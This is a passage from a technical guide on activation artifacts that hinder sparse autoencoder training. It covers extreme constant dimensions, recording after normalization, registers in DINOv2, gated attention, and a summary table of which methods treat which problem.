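Recording the input to an attention or MLP step, after normalization, can remove a constant dimension without changing the SAE. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes such a case in Bird-MAE, a birdsong model. About 80% of the features in the team's TopK SAEs were dead from the start of training. The team compared 300,000 activations with those of DINOv3, a vision model it knew had well-behaved activations, and found one dimension with values between about 2,550 and 4,625 in every row, while most others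 stayed between −10 and 10.

The large value first appeared in the output of the first MLP and remained in the residual stream through all later layers. It did not disrupt the model because the normalization before each attention and MLP step multiplies this dimension by a learned scale close to zero. When OSU NLP Group recorded activations after the normalization that precedes the MLP, SAE training worked normally, although the group does not report the new share of dead features.

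A researcher who normalizes residual activations by hand, without the learned scale, would miss most of the benefit. Dividing each row by its norm would leave the constant dimension as the largest entry in every row.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that RMSNorm limits each entry to at most $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scale, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. But RMSNorm also makes the extreme rows nearly identical. These rows are then moderate in size but still contain almost no information about the text, and an SAE may still learn a feature for them.

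In Pythia 160M, PC1 held 64% of the variance in the last layer's output and 6% after the final normalization. That is a large improvement, but results from before and after normalization are not directly comparable. The residual stream contains everything that later layers can use, whereas a normalized vector is the input to one step, with that step's own learned scale. Normalization also removes the original norm, so the residual stream cannot be rebuilt from the recording alone. Editing a feature after normalization affects only the step that receives it, because the residual connection carries the unedited vector past that step.

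### Changing the model

Vision transformers split an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. Some background patches have extreme norms because the model uses them to store intermediate results. Adding registers, which are extra tokens without image content, gives the model another place to store these results.

Delisle and Tan compared the vision model DINOv2 with a version trained with four registers. They also tested a method that needs no retraining. It finds the MLP neurons that are most active on high-norm patches and moves their largest activations to an added register. All results exclude the registers themselves:

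| Version of DINOv2 | PC1's share of variance | Largest norm relative to median | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 34.3% |
| Standard, PC1 bypass | 96.2% | 57 | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| Register added later, 2 neurons moved | 75.7% | 19 | 8.5% | 34.9% |
| Register added later, 50 neurons moved | 4.0% | 2.3 | 41.5% | 42.9% |
| Trained with registers | 4.0% | 1.7 | 42.8% | 44.1% |

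Registers nearly eliminate the gap between total and content FVU, but they don't improve the SAE's reconstruction, and content FVU rises by about 10 percentage points. One possible reason is that removing extreme patches also removes variance outside PC1 that is easy to reconstruct. The share of features that recur in another run also falls, from 29% to 16% in the version trained with registers. The SAEs were trained on only 512 images, so these results may not hold for larger datasets.

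In a sense, using registers still involves deleting tokens. The extreme activations gather in the register rows, which a script can easily identify and leave out, so the patches can stay in the dataset.

Some design and training choices also reduce extreme activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested several in the 7-billion-parameter models described earlier. A gate on each dimension of the attention output, controlled by the current activation, cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, while a fixed gate cut it only to 1,922. Without weight decay, a routine training setting that keeps weights small, the largest activation reached 12,275.

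These experiments did not measure PC1's share or train SAEs, so the benefit for activation datasets is uncertain. In the two-group example, an extreme value of 202 would leave PC1 with about 14% of the variance. A value of 520, the peak with extra normalization after each step, would still leave it with about 51%.

Developers can change a model's design before training it, but this cannot clean up recordings from an existing model. A model with registers or gates may compute things differently, so features found in it may not describe the original. Even moving activations to a register without retraining changes what later layers receive.

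### Which method treats which problem?

The table includes problems from earlier sections that none of these methods solves:

| Artifact | Methods that treat it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme rows dominate variance and FVU | PC1 bypass with content FVU; normalization, if the score uses normalized rows; registers in vision models | Bypass leaves the PC1 coefficient unexplained; normalization leaves near-identical rows |
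| Unstable features at the top of importance rankings | PC1 bypass; excluding PC1-aligned features | Many other features still differ between runs |
| Long rows claim too many features | Normalization; cosine scoring | With cosine scoring, long rows still dominate the squared error |
| Extreme rows shift the mean | Geometric median; PC1 bypass | The rows stay in the dataset |
| Constant dimensions and the dead features they cause | Mean-centering; recording after a learned scale that suppresses them | Features can still die for other reasons |
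| A few directions hold nearly all the variance | Whitening | Higher total error |
| Padding saved as text or visible to real tokens | None of these; correct masks and positions | Existing recordings may need to be redone |
| Format tokens | None of these; token labels and separate scores | Some hold useful information about the text |
| Traces of position, truncation and packing | None of these; length controls and tests at several context lengths | Ordinary rows still encode position |
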